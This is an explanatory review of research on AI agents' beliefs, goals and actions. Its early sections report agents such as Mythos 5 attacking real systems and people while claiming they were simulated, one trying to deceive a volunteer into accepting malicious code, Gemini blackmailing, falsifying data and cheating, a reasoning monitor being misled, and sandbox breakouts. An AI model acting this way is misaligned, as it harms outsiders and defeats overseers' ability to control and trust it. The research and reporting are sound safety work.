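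| Model | What Anthropic changed | Went on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a prohibition from the operator | 0% |
| Research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| Research model | Made the company's name fictitious | 100% |
| Research model | Inserted the thought that the situation was real | 0% |
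| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added evidence that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added an outright statement that it was real | 0% |

The rows can be compared only within the same model, because Anthropic started the reruns at different kinds of moments for different models and counted different actions. For Opus 4.7, for example, it counted even reading the company's public pages.

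Opus 4.7 already believed the company was real, so further evidence of that made no difference. It had a different false belief, that the company had agreed to take part. When the researchers asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. It had apparently never asked itself who had given permission, and it raised the issue of permission in only 1.5% of reruns. Its behavior therefore reflects both a false belief and carelessness about checking that belief.

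The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring after the reruns. From the point where it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have needed about 120 more actions to have an even chance of stopping. If the stretches were not independent, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. But the model seems to have preferred to avoid the attack. When the researchers changed the instructions to let it end an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target.

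Mythos 5's behavior is the hardest to explain. Adding evidence that the system was real raised the share of reruns in which it said so, or at least allowed for the possibility, from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. Only the outright statement that the system was real stopped it from using its original route, and even then it searched for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

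Mythos 5's reading of the evidence was also one-sided. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of each action separately, without the rest of the run, and asked whether they came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of them real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated such results as signs of the real internet in 1% of cases. The research model had the same bias to a lesser degree. Its figures were 66% for the fresh copies and 31% while it was actively considering the question.

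Anthropic was assessing its own products and used language models to classify most of the results. It trusts differences between conditions more than the absolute percentages. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

Agents can also be wrong about how a test works. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI agents involved in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers.

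### When an agent takes the setting for a game

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers have usually worried that it makes models behave better than they would in real use, in which case tests would underestimate how often models misbehave.

Google DeepMind found that the effect can also be the opposite. It ran its Gemini model through three sets of tests in which an agent could achieve its goal by acting unethically. In one, an agent had to complete a clinic's patient records before an audit, although some of the data did not exist. In another, an agent learned that an executive was about to erase it and was having an affair, which gave it the means to blackmail him. A second language model read Gemini's full reasoning and recorded whether Gemini thought the situation was artificial and, if so, what it took the situation to be.

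| What Gemini took the situation to be | Unethical actions compared with its average |
|---|---|
| A trap meant to provoke a violation | Avoided them |
| A test of safety or ethics | Fewer |
| A puzzle or test of skill | More |
| A simulation or role-play | More |

When Gemini clearly recognised that a setting was artificial, it acted unethically almost as often as it did overall, because this recognition made unethical action more likely in some cases and less likely in others. In the blackmail test, its reasoning sometimes described the story's details as clues and blackmail as the solution. Sometimes it treated a task as both an ethics test and a puzzle. In one run, it called the task "a classic AI ethics test" but still falsified the data, remarking "this is an incredibly clever puzzle!"

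The third set of tests shows how a task can invite this reading. An agent has 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024. After each wrong guess, a program answers "higher" or "lower", but 30% of these answers are false. After k answers, even the best strategy has at most a 1.4^k/1,024 chance of getting the next guess right. Summed over 15 guesses, these limits give an honest player less than a 38% chance of success. The agent could also look up the number. The instructions prohibited cheating, but Gemini frequently cheated, though somewhat less often when it could give up instead. An agent that notices that it is unlikely to succeed honestly may conclude that the real puzzle is to find another way.

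Google DeepMind does not claim that these readings caused the behaviour. Gemini might decide what to do first and then describe the situation to fit, in which case its stated reasoning would be unfaithful. Anthropic's reruns are better evidence of cause, at least for its research model. The model never stopped when Anthropic inserted the thought that the internet was simulated, and always stopped when Anthropic inserted the thought that the internet was real.

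If an agent is in a game, taking the prize by unconventional means may be harmless, like an actor's threat on stage. For this reason, Google DeepMind warns against concluding from such tests alone that a model is unethical. But a model that readily treats tasks as puzzles may do the same with real office work. Awareness of a test can also make misbehaviour more or less likely, so the rate in real use could be higher or lower than the rate in a test.

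### Mistaken belief and indifference to harm

An agent may attack a real system because it thinks the system is simulated, or because it doesn't much mind if the system is real. Suppose that finishing an exercise is worth B to the agent, that harming a real system costs it H, and that it puts the probability of the system being real at p. If it maximises expected value, it goes ahead when

B > p·H

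A mistaken agent has a low p, and an indifferent one has a low H. The observer can infer only the product of the two, much as one can infer only the product of β and U from choices under the Boltzmann rule. As with the coding agent that edited the failing test, correct information would help only if the agent was mistaken.

Mythos 5's behaviour fits neither extreme. In one exchange, Anthropic's researchers asked it how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. Taken at face value, this means going ahead made sense only if H was less than 20 times B. It gave up its route when a message stated outright that the system was real, so H was presumably greater than B. An agent for which harming strangers' computers is worse than failing an exercise, but less than 20 times worse, is not wholly indifferent, though most people would still call it reckless.

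The researchers then asked Mythos 5 why it was going ahead if there was a 5% chance of harm. It replied that the true figure was 1 or 2% at most. This kind of reply was typical. In 56% of cases where Mythos 5 had admitted some chance of real harm, it responded to the same challenge by saying that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in 7% of these cases. Behavioural models normally treat an agent's beliefs as an input to its choice, but here the choice seems to have shaped the belief.

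The timing of Mythos 5's answers supports the same conclusion. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. Within about 200 further actions the figure had dropped to around 15%, and by the time it released the code it was close to zero, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown stronger. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when assured that the operators would not read its answer (27% compared with 13%). Measurements of its internal activity hinted at unspoken doubts, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive.

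Some of the behaviour may have come from momentum rather than any view about harm. When the researchers inserted a reminder to deal only with systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns. When three more turns separated the reminder from the decision, it stopped in only 40%. Bratman's agents also stick to their plans but can override them, whereas Mythos 5 did so reliably only when it had just read the reason to stop.

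In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report* on 122 runs of a security exercise on seven models in late July. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, and the other was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

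AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, so an accidental connection cannot explain what they did. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules, but in others the agent had everything it needed and still acted against outsiders, so impossible tasks cannot explain all of the behavior. AISI describes the evidence about what the agents believed as mixed.

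Later findings make it harder to blame the attacks on mistaken belief alone. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, AISI explicitly told Mythos 5 that a real person was on the other side, and the rate of attacks did not fall. Several times, the model acknowledged that an action would be harmful and took it anyway. It also often wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated, and it almost never considered the harm it might do.

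Mythos 5 can also hold a narrower false belief, that only the people are fake. In Anthropic's simulated reconstructions of the incidents, it described the computer systems as real but the people as bots or actors in 24% of the runs in which it did something severely harmful. A belief that persists after the model is told otherwise, and narrows to cover whoever is about to be harmed, explains little unless something else sustains it.

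Some outside experts would put less weight on the agents' minds. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that the evaluators asked a system to hack and it hacked, and that talk of agents going rogue can hide the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more concerned that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes when they look useful. Both can be right, because the exercises explain why the agents were attacking anything but not why they chose real targets.

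The best-supported explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour is that it had a weak concern about harm and a strong tendency to continue, which together made the simulation hypothesis attractive and kept the model from checking it. The false belief about permission explains more of Opus 4.7's behaviour, since a notice on the target's system removed most of that behaviour. Clear limits in the prompt would probably have been enough to prevent the behaviour in Opus 4.7, and a way to quit might have been enough for the research model, but an evaluator could not rely on either for Mythos 5.

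Mythos 5's stated belief that its targets were simulated also misled a monitor that Anthropic tested. The monitor is a language model that reads agents' reasoning and actions to detect dangerous behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, but about half when the researchers removed the reasoning.

### Better behaviour and more suspicion

In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The newer models were less likely to decide that they were in a simulation, and less likely to act harmfully even when they did. The second difference suggests that something besides their reading of the situation had also changed.

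In every harmful run, the model had described the setting, or the people in it, as fake. It was right in these tests, so the researchers can't tell whether the newer models would make the same judgement, and act on it, when it was wrong. Anthropic suspects that training contributes to the problem, because models do much of their learning in simulated environments and may come to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

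Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, broke out of a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. According to the technology site XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested.

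An evaluator could separate the two by making the same model more or less suspicious that it is being tested and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Google DeepMind cites an earlier test of this kind, in which a Claude Opus model misbehaved more when researchers altered its internal activity so that it mentioned being tested less. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts it audited, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse.

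## Measuring whether an AI agent pursues a goal and acts on what it knows

Saying that Mythos 5 wanted to finish its exercise explains a computer program by its beliefs and desires, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program can predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, then asking what it should do. She could in principle use the physics of the chip or the program's code instead, but either would take far too long. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if describing it as having them predicts its behaviour well.

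The intentional stance connects what an agent believes, what it wants and what it does. An observer can usually guess what an animal wants, because most situations involve feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating, and can then work out what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that observers of language models lack this starting point because researchers still dispute what drives the models have, if any. It adds that a chatbot's only actions are its words, so when it contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement it believed. An agent that edits files or runs programs also takes actions that an observer can compare with what it says.

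### How much a goal helps to predict behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. In its example, a mouse in a grid may or may not be looking for cheese. An observer predicts the mouse's moves twice, first assuming that it pursues cheese and then assuming that it moves at random. The more accurate the first prediction is than the second, the more goal-directed the mouse is towards cheese.

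An incompetent mouse can still have a goal, so the researchers allow for every level of competence. For each level of success the mouse could have, they take the most random behaviour that would produce it, and they keep whichever of these predictions fits the mouse best. For a single choice among n options, the score is

max over p of E[log₂ p(a) − log₂(1/n)]

Here a is the option the agent takes, p is a prediction based on the goal, and E is the average over the agent's choices. The predictions follow the Boltzmann rule, where β can take any value. Suppose the mouse chooses between two passages, one of which leads to cheese.

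| How often the mouse takes the cheese passage | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 1 |

The mouse that never goes to the cheese scores as highly as the one that always does, because neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that one might prefer to give the first mouse a negative score. That would require deciding whether it is avoiding the cheese or pursuing it incompetently, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it is impossible to tell which from behaviour alone.

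A more practical problem is that the score doesn't distinguish weak desire from poor perception. The mouse that finds the cheese 60% of the time may not care much about cheese, or it may want it badly but have a poor sense of smell, and its score is close to zero in both cases.

### Allowing for what a model can do

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

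GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

R is the reward the model earns on a task, R₀ is what it would earn by acting at random, and R* is what it would earn by fully using its abilities. A score of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and 1 means it does as well as it can.

To estimate R*, the researchers break a task into parts and test the model on each part separately. In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. The researchers first ask the model only for the height of one block and record its error. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose that towers built at random average 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers 16.6 cm and the model's 16.2 cm. The model's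 goal-directedness is then (16.2 − 15)/(16.6 − 15), or 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1, because the simulated builder measures just as badly.

Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which takes thought but no measuring. In a harder version, the model had to build the towers, while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes added an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these demands.

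In spring 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most did not make full use of their abilities, although no task had more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. The greater length of the larger tasks did not explain the drop.

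Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but the encouragement fell far short of closing the gap. The models' ranking was roughly the same on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models as well as the task. In most cases, models with higher scores were also more likely to rebuild a tower that kept falling down.

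The researchers assume that a model tries hard on the separate parts. If it is careless there too, they will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. They also measure only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Its developers may have trained it to finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early may be trading accuracy for speed, as Ortega and Braun's agent does when further thought isn't worth the effort. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal that saves energy. All eight models are now old. The researchers also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's replies.

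### A useless key and a blurred map

Some apparent failures to pursue a goal may come from false beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both an agent's behaviour and its internal representations. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and examine. It saw a text grid showing walls, its own position and a goal square, and moved one square at a time.

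The agent chose a best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as expected if the agent was navigating towards the goal rather than following habits such as always going right.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key had no use, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71% versus 76%).

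Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it treated the grid as a game in which keys matter. An observer using inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that the agent values keys. That conclusion would predict the agent's detours here, but it might be wrong about the agent's behavior in settings less like a game.

To find out what the agent believed about the grid, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations. The probes classified each square as containing the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The best probes were correct about 70% of the time. They usually placed the agent and the goal in about the right area, but often marked several neighbouring squares as well, and they were poor at locating walls.

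The researchers then compared each move with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one, so the agent may have been pursuing its goal with mistaken beliefs about where things were. Some of these matches must be coincidence, because there are only four directions and in open areas two of them often lead towards the goal. About 87% of moves were optimal on the real grid, a higher share than on the decoded map. The agent evidently used information that the probe did not recover, so the decoded map is an incomplete record of what it believed.

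### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of several arguments that use the mouse, the grid has no cheese, so every route is equally good and a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one that is searching. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score in this grid, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. This is a good reason not to infer much from a score when the agent's choices make no difference, but an observer can avoid the problem by adding cheese to the grid.

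A harder problem is that a goal can always be described more specifically. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within an hour. Any behaviour that fits one description also fits some narrower ones, and no list of goals can include them all.

However, an evaluator only needs to distinguish between goals on the list that would lead to different actions in situations that matter to her. For the coding agent that edited a failing test, she has to find out whether its goal is working code or only a passing test. Even then, she won't know its exact goal, and it may act unexpectedly in situations her tests didn't cover.

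Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice that can see each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to think. The usual measures avoid this problem by assuming that nothing else in the environment responds to the agent. Without that assumption, the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Such interactions matter for agents that negotiate or work with people, but none of the experiments with blocks and grids addresses them.

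They argue that looking inside the agent may not help, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, but it had to compare the fixed weights of many separate networks. Arghal and colleagues instead read the changing activations of one network as it worked, and decoded the positions of the agent and the goal square rather than the goal itself. The classifier's failure gives reason to doubt that a probe trained on one model will work on another, but it does not show that probes fail within a single model.

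Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits a particular way of modelling it. Dennett's view allows for this, since two descriptions of the same system can both be right if both predict well. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the reply that such measures are still useful tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would rather observe how agents behave in realistic simulations, though they admit that the simulations will become outdated as people's uses of agents change.

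Their argument makes an unqualified claim like "this model is highly goal-directed" hard to defend. A score needs a stated goal, setting and alternative for comparison. It can still be informative once these are specified. The stable ranking of models across Everitt and colleagues' tasks suggests that their scores were informative, at least for tasks with blocks.

### Splitting a bad choice into two parts

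An agent with a goal may still fail to act on what it knows. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this failure separately from ignorance. They again used GPT-OSS-20B, in a single grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. The agent's state consisted of its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, which gave 142 possible states.

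They estimated the agent's beliefs with probes for each of these three things, then multiplied the three results to get a probability for every possible state. To estimate its preferences, they used one-step inverse reinforcement learning, which gives each state a value and assumes that the agent uses the Boltzmann rule to choose among the states one move away. They calculated each state's value from the model's activations in that state, and adjusted the calculation to make the agent's actual moves as probable as possible.

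Regret is the value an agent loses by not taking the best action. Since the agent may not know its state, the researchers average the regret over the states it might be in, and divide the result into two parts:

gap = (value of the best single action, given the belief) − (value of the action taken)

information = (value of acting with full knowledge) − (value of the best single action, given the belief)

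All the values are averages over the agent's estimated belief. The first part is the belief-action gap, which the agent could have avoided by using what it already believed. The second is the value of perfect information, which it could have gained only by learning its true state.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it is in a place where it should go up, and a 0.4 chance that it is in one where it should go down. The correct move is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The agent can expect 0.4 if it goes down, 0.6 if it goes up, and 1 if it knows where it is. If it goes down, its regret is therefore 0.6, made up of a gap of 0.2 from choosing the worse move given its beliefs and 0.4 from the missing information.

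| Belief (up / down) | Move | Regret | Belief-action gap | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | Down | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | Up | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | Down | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | Down | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the agent did the best it could but may still turn out to be wrong. In the third, it acted against a fairly confident belief, and more information would hardly have helped.

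### What reasoning changed

Okcu and colleagues applied this to 3,194 decisions, each made with and without reasoning. To prevent reasoning, they forced the model to name a move immediately after reading the grid. The table also gives separate figures for the 762 decisions made in states absent from the probes' training data. Entropy measures how widely a belief is spread over the possible states.

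| Average | All decisions, before → after reasoning | New states, before → after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.681 → 0.582 | 0.700 → 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 → 0.268 | 0.316 → 0.199 |
| Value of information | 0.214 → 0.314 | 0.384 → 0.472 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 → 2.085 | 2.788 → 3.020 |

With β set to 1, a gap of 0.467 means that the value model assigns the favoured move about 1.6 times the probability of the move the agent made. After reasoning, the ratio falls to about 1.3. The decoded beliefs also became vaguer. In new states, the probe identified the agent's exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning made the agent's moves more consistent with its beliefs without making its beliefs about the grid more precise.

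The drop in the gap may overstate the improvement, because a less certain belief can shrink the gap by itself. In the toy case, suppose the agent goes down both times but its belief changes from 0.6/0.4 to 0.5/0.5. Regret and the gap fall, while entropy and the value of information rise, as in the table. Reasoning did change the agent's moves, but these averages do not show how much of the drop came from better moves. A fairer comparison would use the same belief and values to score both moves.

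The agent was also probably less unsure than the probes suggest, since the text of the grid marks its position. When Okcu and colleagues asked the model directly which neighbouring squares were blocked in 15 test states, it was right every time, while the probes made mistakes. The spread of a decoded belief may therefore reflect the probe's limitations more than the agent's uncertainty.

The estimate of preferences is weaker still. In states it had not been fitted to, the value model predicted only 45% of the agent's moves after reasoning and 29% before, when guessing among the four directions would give 25%. If the model is wrong about what the agent values, a move that served the agent's real preferences will look like a failure to act on them. In a separate experiment, the researchers fitted the same kind of model to the best moves instead of the agent's own, and its accuracy rose to 96%.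 The activations therefore contained enough information to pick out the best move. Either the agent failed to use that information, or its moves were influenced by something that a one-step model cannot represent.

In three decisions, the agent walked into a wall even though, when the researchers asked, it correctly said that the way was blocked. These are the clearest cases of a gap between what the agent knew and what it did, and they do not depend on the value model. But three cases are very few, and the question may have prompted a check that the agent did not make when it chose its move.

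To see when the agent decided, the researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and made it name a move immediately. The probability of the move it eventually made averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The agent changed its preferred move six times on average before settling, typically 49% of the way through the text. When its reasoning stated a decision, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, by about 520 word fragments on average. An evaluator could tell when the preference had settled only in hindsight, because even when a move's probability was above 0.9, the agent had a 9% chance of changing its preference later.

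Corrected beliefs explain few of these changes in the model's preferred move. The researchers repeatedly asked the model six questions about its current state, such as whether it had the key. Of 682 changes in its preferred move, only 14 coincided with a change in whether any of its answers was correct. The written reasoning had much more influence. When the researchers gave the model one grid with reasoning from a different decision, it usually named the move that the reasoning supported. Adding one sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct always changed its answer when its first choice had a probability below 0.7, and did so in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was 0.95 or above.

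### Working out the best option and choosing another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied a similar failure without estimating beliefs or preferences. Their agent, Google's Gemma2 27B, had 50 turns to press coloured buttons, each with its own unknown average reward. The researchers told it to follow a standard method called upper confidence bound, which adds each button's average reward so far to a bonus that is larger for rarely pressed buttons, then picks the button with the highest total. The agent had to write out this calculation before choosing, so the researchers could check whether it knew the right choice.

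The agent's calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. When it did, the agent pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58% (64% according to the paper's introduction), it pressed the best-scoring of the buttons it had already tried, although its calculation had identified an untried one as better. The researchers call this the knowing-doing gap.

The agent seems to have had particular trouble giving up a known reward to learn about an unknown one. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the method it was supposed to follow. A preference for immediate reward would explain this, as would a habit of repeating rewarded choices. Either way, the agent already knew the right choice, so explaining the method again would probably not have helped.

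Training did reduce the underlying greediness. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a smaller Gemma2 model for reasoning that led to good results, and the model then tried more of the buttons. An extra reward for trying new buttons raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. They did not test frontier models, and Gemma2 is several generations old.

### Why an agent that reads correctly acts wrongly

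Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, looked for the same gap in current systems. They compared 17 fast systems that write no reasoning with GPT-6.1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Most of the fast systems were System One models, which choose an agent's next action from a list in a single step, and three were ordinary language models with their reasoning switched off. In each of 19,663 situations, from household simulations to customer service, the researchers asked the systems for the next action and, separately, for facts such as whether the last action had worked.

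For the six most accurate systems, between 73% and 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. The researchers attribute most of these systems' errors to poor choices rather than misreading. But the systems answered every question correctly in most situations, so most of their errors would occur there even if how well they read had no effect on how they acted.

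| System | Situations with every fact right | Errors that fall in those situations | Error rate, every fact right | Error rate, some fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 94% | 85% | 10% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89% | 81% | 17% | 32% |
| JEV | 83% | 73% | 21% | 38% |

Each system made errors more often after misreading something. Still, such a high share of errors followed correct reading that better reading alone would not prevent most errors. In the household simulation, 34% of the actions counted as GPT-6.1's errors after correct reading were not real mistakes, because they were as good as the expected answer.

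The factual questions might also have left out something the system needed to know. Li and colleagues therefore built 1,200 situations in which the answers to those questions determined the correct action. Each situation had four ordered rules, and the system had to apply the first one whose condition held. JEV, a commercial System One model, chose correctly every time when it received only the facts. When it had to find them in a record of past events, it answered nearly all the factual questions correctly but chose the right action only 79% of the time. In half of its 251 errors, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one that also applied. In most of the others, it responded to a true fact that the rules did not mention.

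JEV could do each part of the task but had trouble doing them together. Adding its own earlier answers to the record raised its accuracy to 97%, even though those answers contained no new information. The cause of errors differed between models. Clef, another model, improved by 33 percentage points when the researchers removed the irrelevant facts. GPT-6.1 was right 93% of the time, and most of its errors came from misreading a fact, so a summary of its own answers did not help.

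On ordinary tasks, lists of facts helped much less. In 644 situations from the household simulation, giving JEV all the facts relevant to its decision improved its accuracy by 5 points. Giving it the next sub-goal, such as finding an object or taking it to the sink, improved accuracy by 16 points. JEV named the correct sub-goal only 67% of the time when asked. A sub-goal reveals part of the answer, so some improvement was inevitable. But the result suggests that JEV often had correct information about where everything was and failed to identify what to do first.

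Li and colleagues attribute most of GPT-6.1's errors in customer service to a different cause, caution. When the expected next step was to use a tool, usually to make a change the customer had just confirmed, GPT-6.1 wrote to the customer again in 17% of cases and rechecked a record in another 5%. These two habits account for 80% of its errors. An agent that considers an unwanted change worse than a short delay may have understood the situation and acted on its preferences, but the test would still count this as a failure to act on what it knew.

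## Drawing out the reasons of people

If a human clerk asked a customer to confirm the same change twice, a researcher could ask the clerk whether she was being careful or had forgotten the first answer. Her reply would probably be sensible, but it could still be wrong. The risk depends on when the researcher asks and what the question is about. The clerk can more easily say what is on her mind as she works than explain an hour later what made her ask twice.

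### Thinking aloud

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that researchers who use people's reports need a theory of how people produce them, just as physicists who weigh things need a theory of the balance. In their theory, a person can report only what she is attending to, or what she attended to earlier and still remembers. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head can report intermediate results, such as 7 × 45 = 315, because she attends to them. But if she adds 3 and 4, she retrieves 7 from memory in one step and can report only that answer.

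In a think-aloud study, the researcher asks a person to say whatever comes to mind while she works on a task, and reminds her to keep talking if she goes quiet. The researcher then transcribes the recording, divides the transcript into short statements and codes each one, for instance as a goal, a move or a judgement of a move. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three things the person may have to do to speak.

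| What she has to do | Example | Predicted effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Voice words already in her head | Say the digits she is multiplying | None |
| Put other thoughts into words | Say where she pictures a disc going | She may be slower |
| Explain, or select thoughts of a requested kind | Say why she moved the disc | She may do the task differently |

In the first two cases, she reports what she would have attended to anyway. To explain herself, she may have to look for a reason she had not thought of, which she can then use. In a 1962 experiment by Gagné and Smith, people who had to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi needed fewer moves, and later did better on a version with more discs. A follow-up by Wilder and Harvey found a similar reduction in moves when people gave their reasons silently, so the benefit came from finding reasons rather than speaking. By contrast,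 Newell and Simon found that seven people who thought aloud while proving theorems in logic explored much the same steps as 64 who worked in silence.

In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who reported their thoughts with people who worked silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, but describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance. Every kind of reporting tended to make people slower.

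Thinking aloud can help people on some tasks and hinder them on others, even if its average effect is near zero. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, found that it raised older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test of reasoning about visual patterns. Other researchers have reported that it makes it harder for people to recognise faces and to solve puzzles that depend on sudden insight.

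The meta-analysis also doesn't show whether the reports are true or complete, because it compared only how well and how fast people worked. There is good evidence that reports on simple tasks are true. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which people stated a rule before sorting each card. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would.

Completeness is a bigger problem. People tend to stop talking when a task gets hard, and they no longer notice steps they have practised often enough. A researcher can therefore rely more on what a protocol contains than on what it leaves out. Leading questions don't fill the gaps, because a participant who is asked "Did you use this subgoal?" can say yes without remembering anything. An unprompted remark that she is trying to free the largest disc is much better evidence that she has that subgoal.

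### Wrong answers to "Why?"

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked people to explain their responses and compared the explanations with causes the experimenters could measure. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

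In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say Tide. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Students could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

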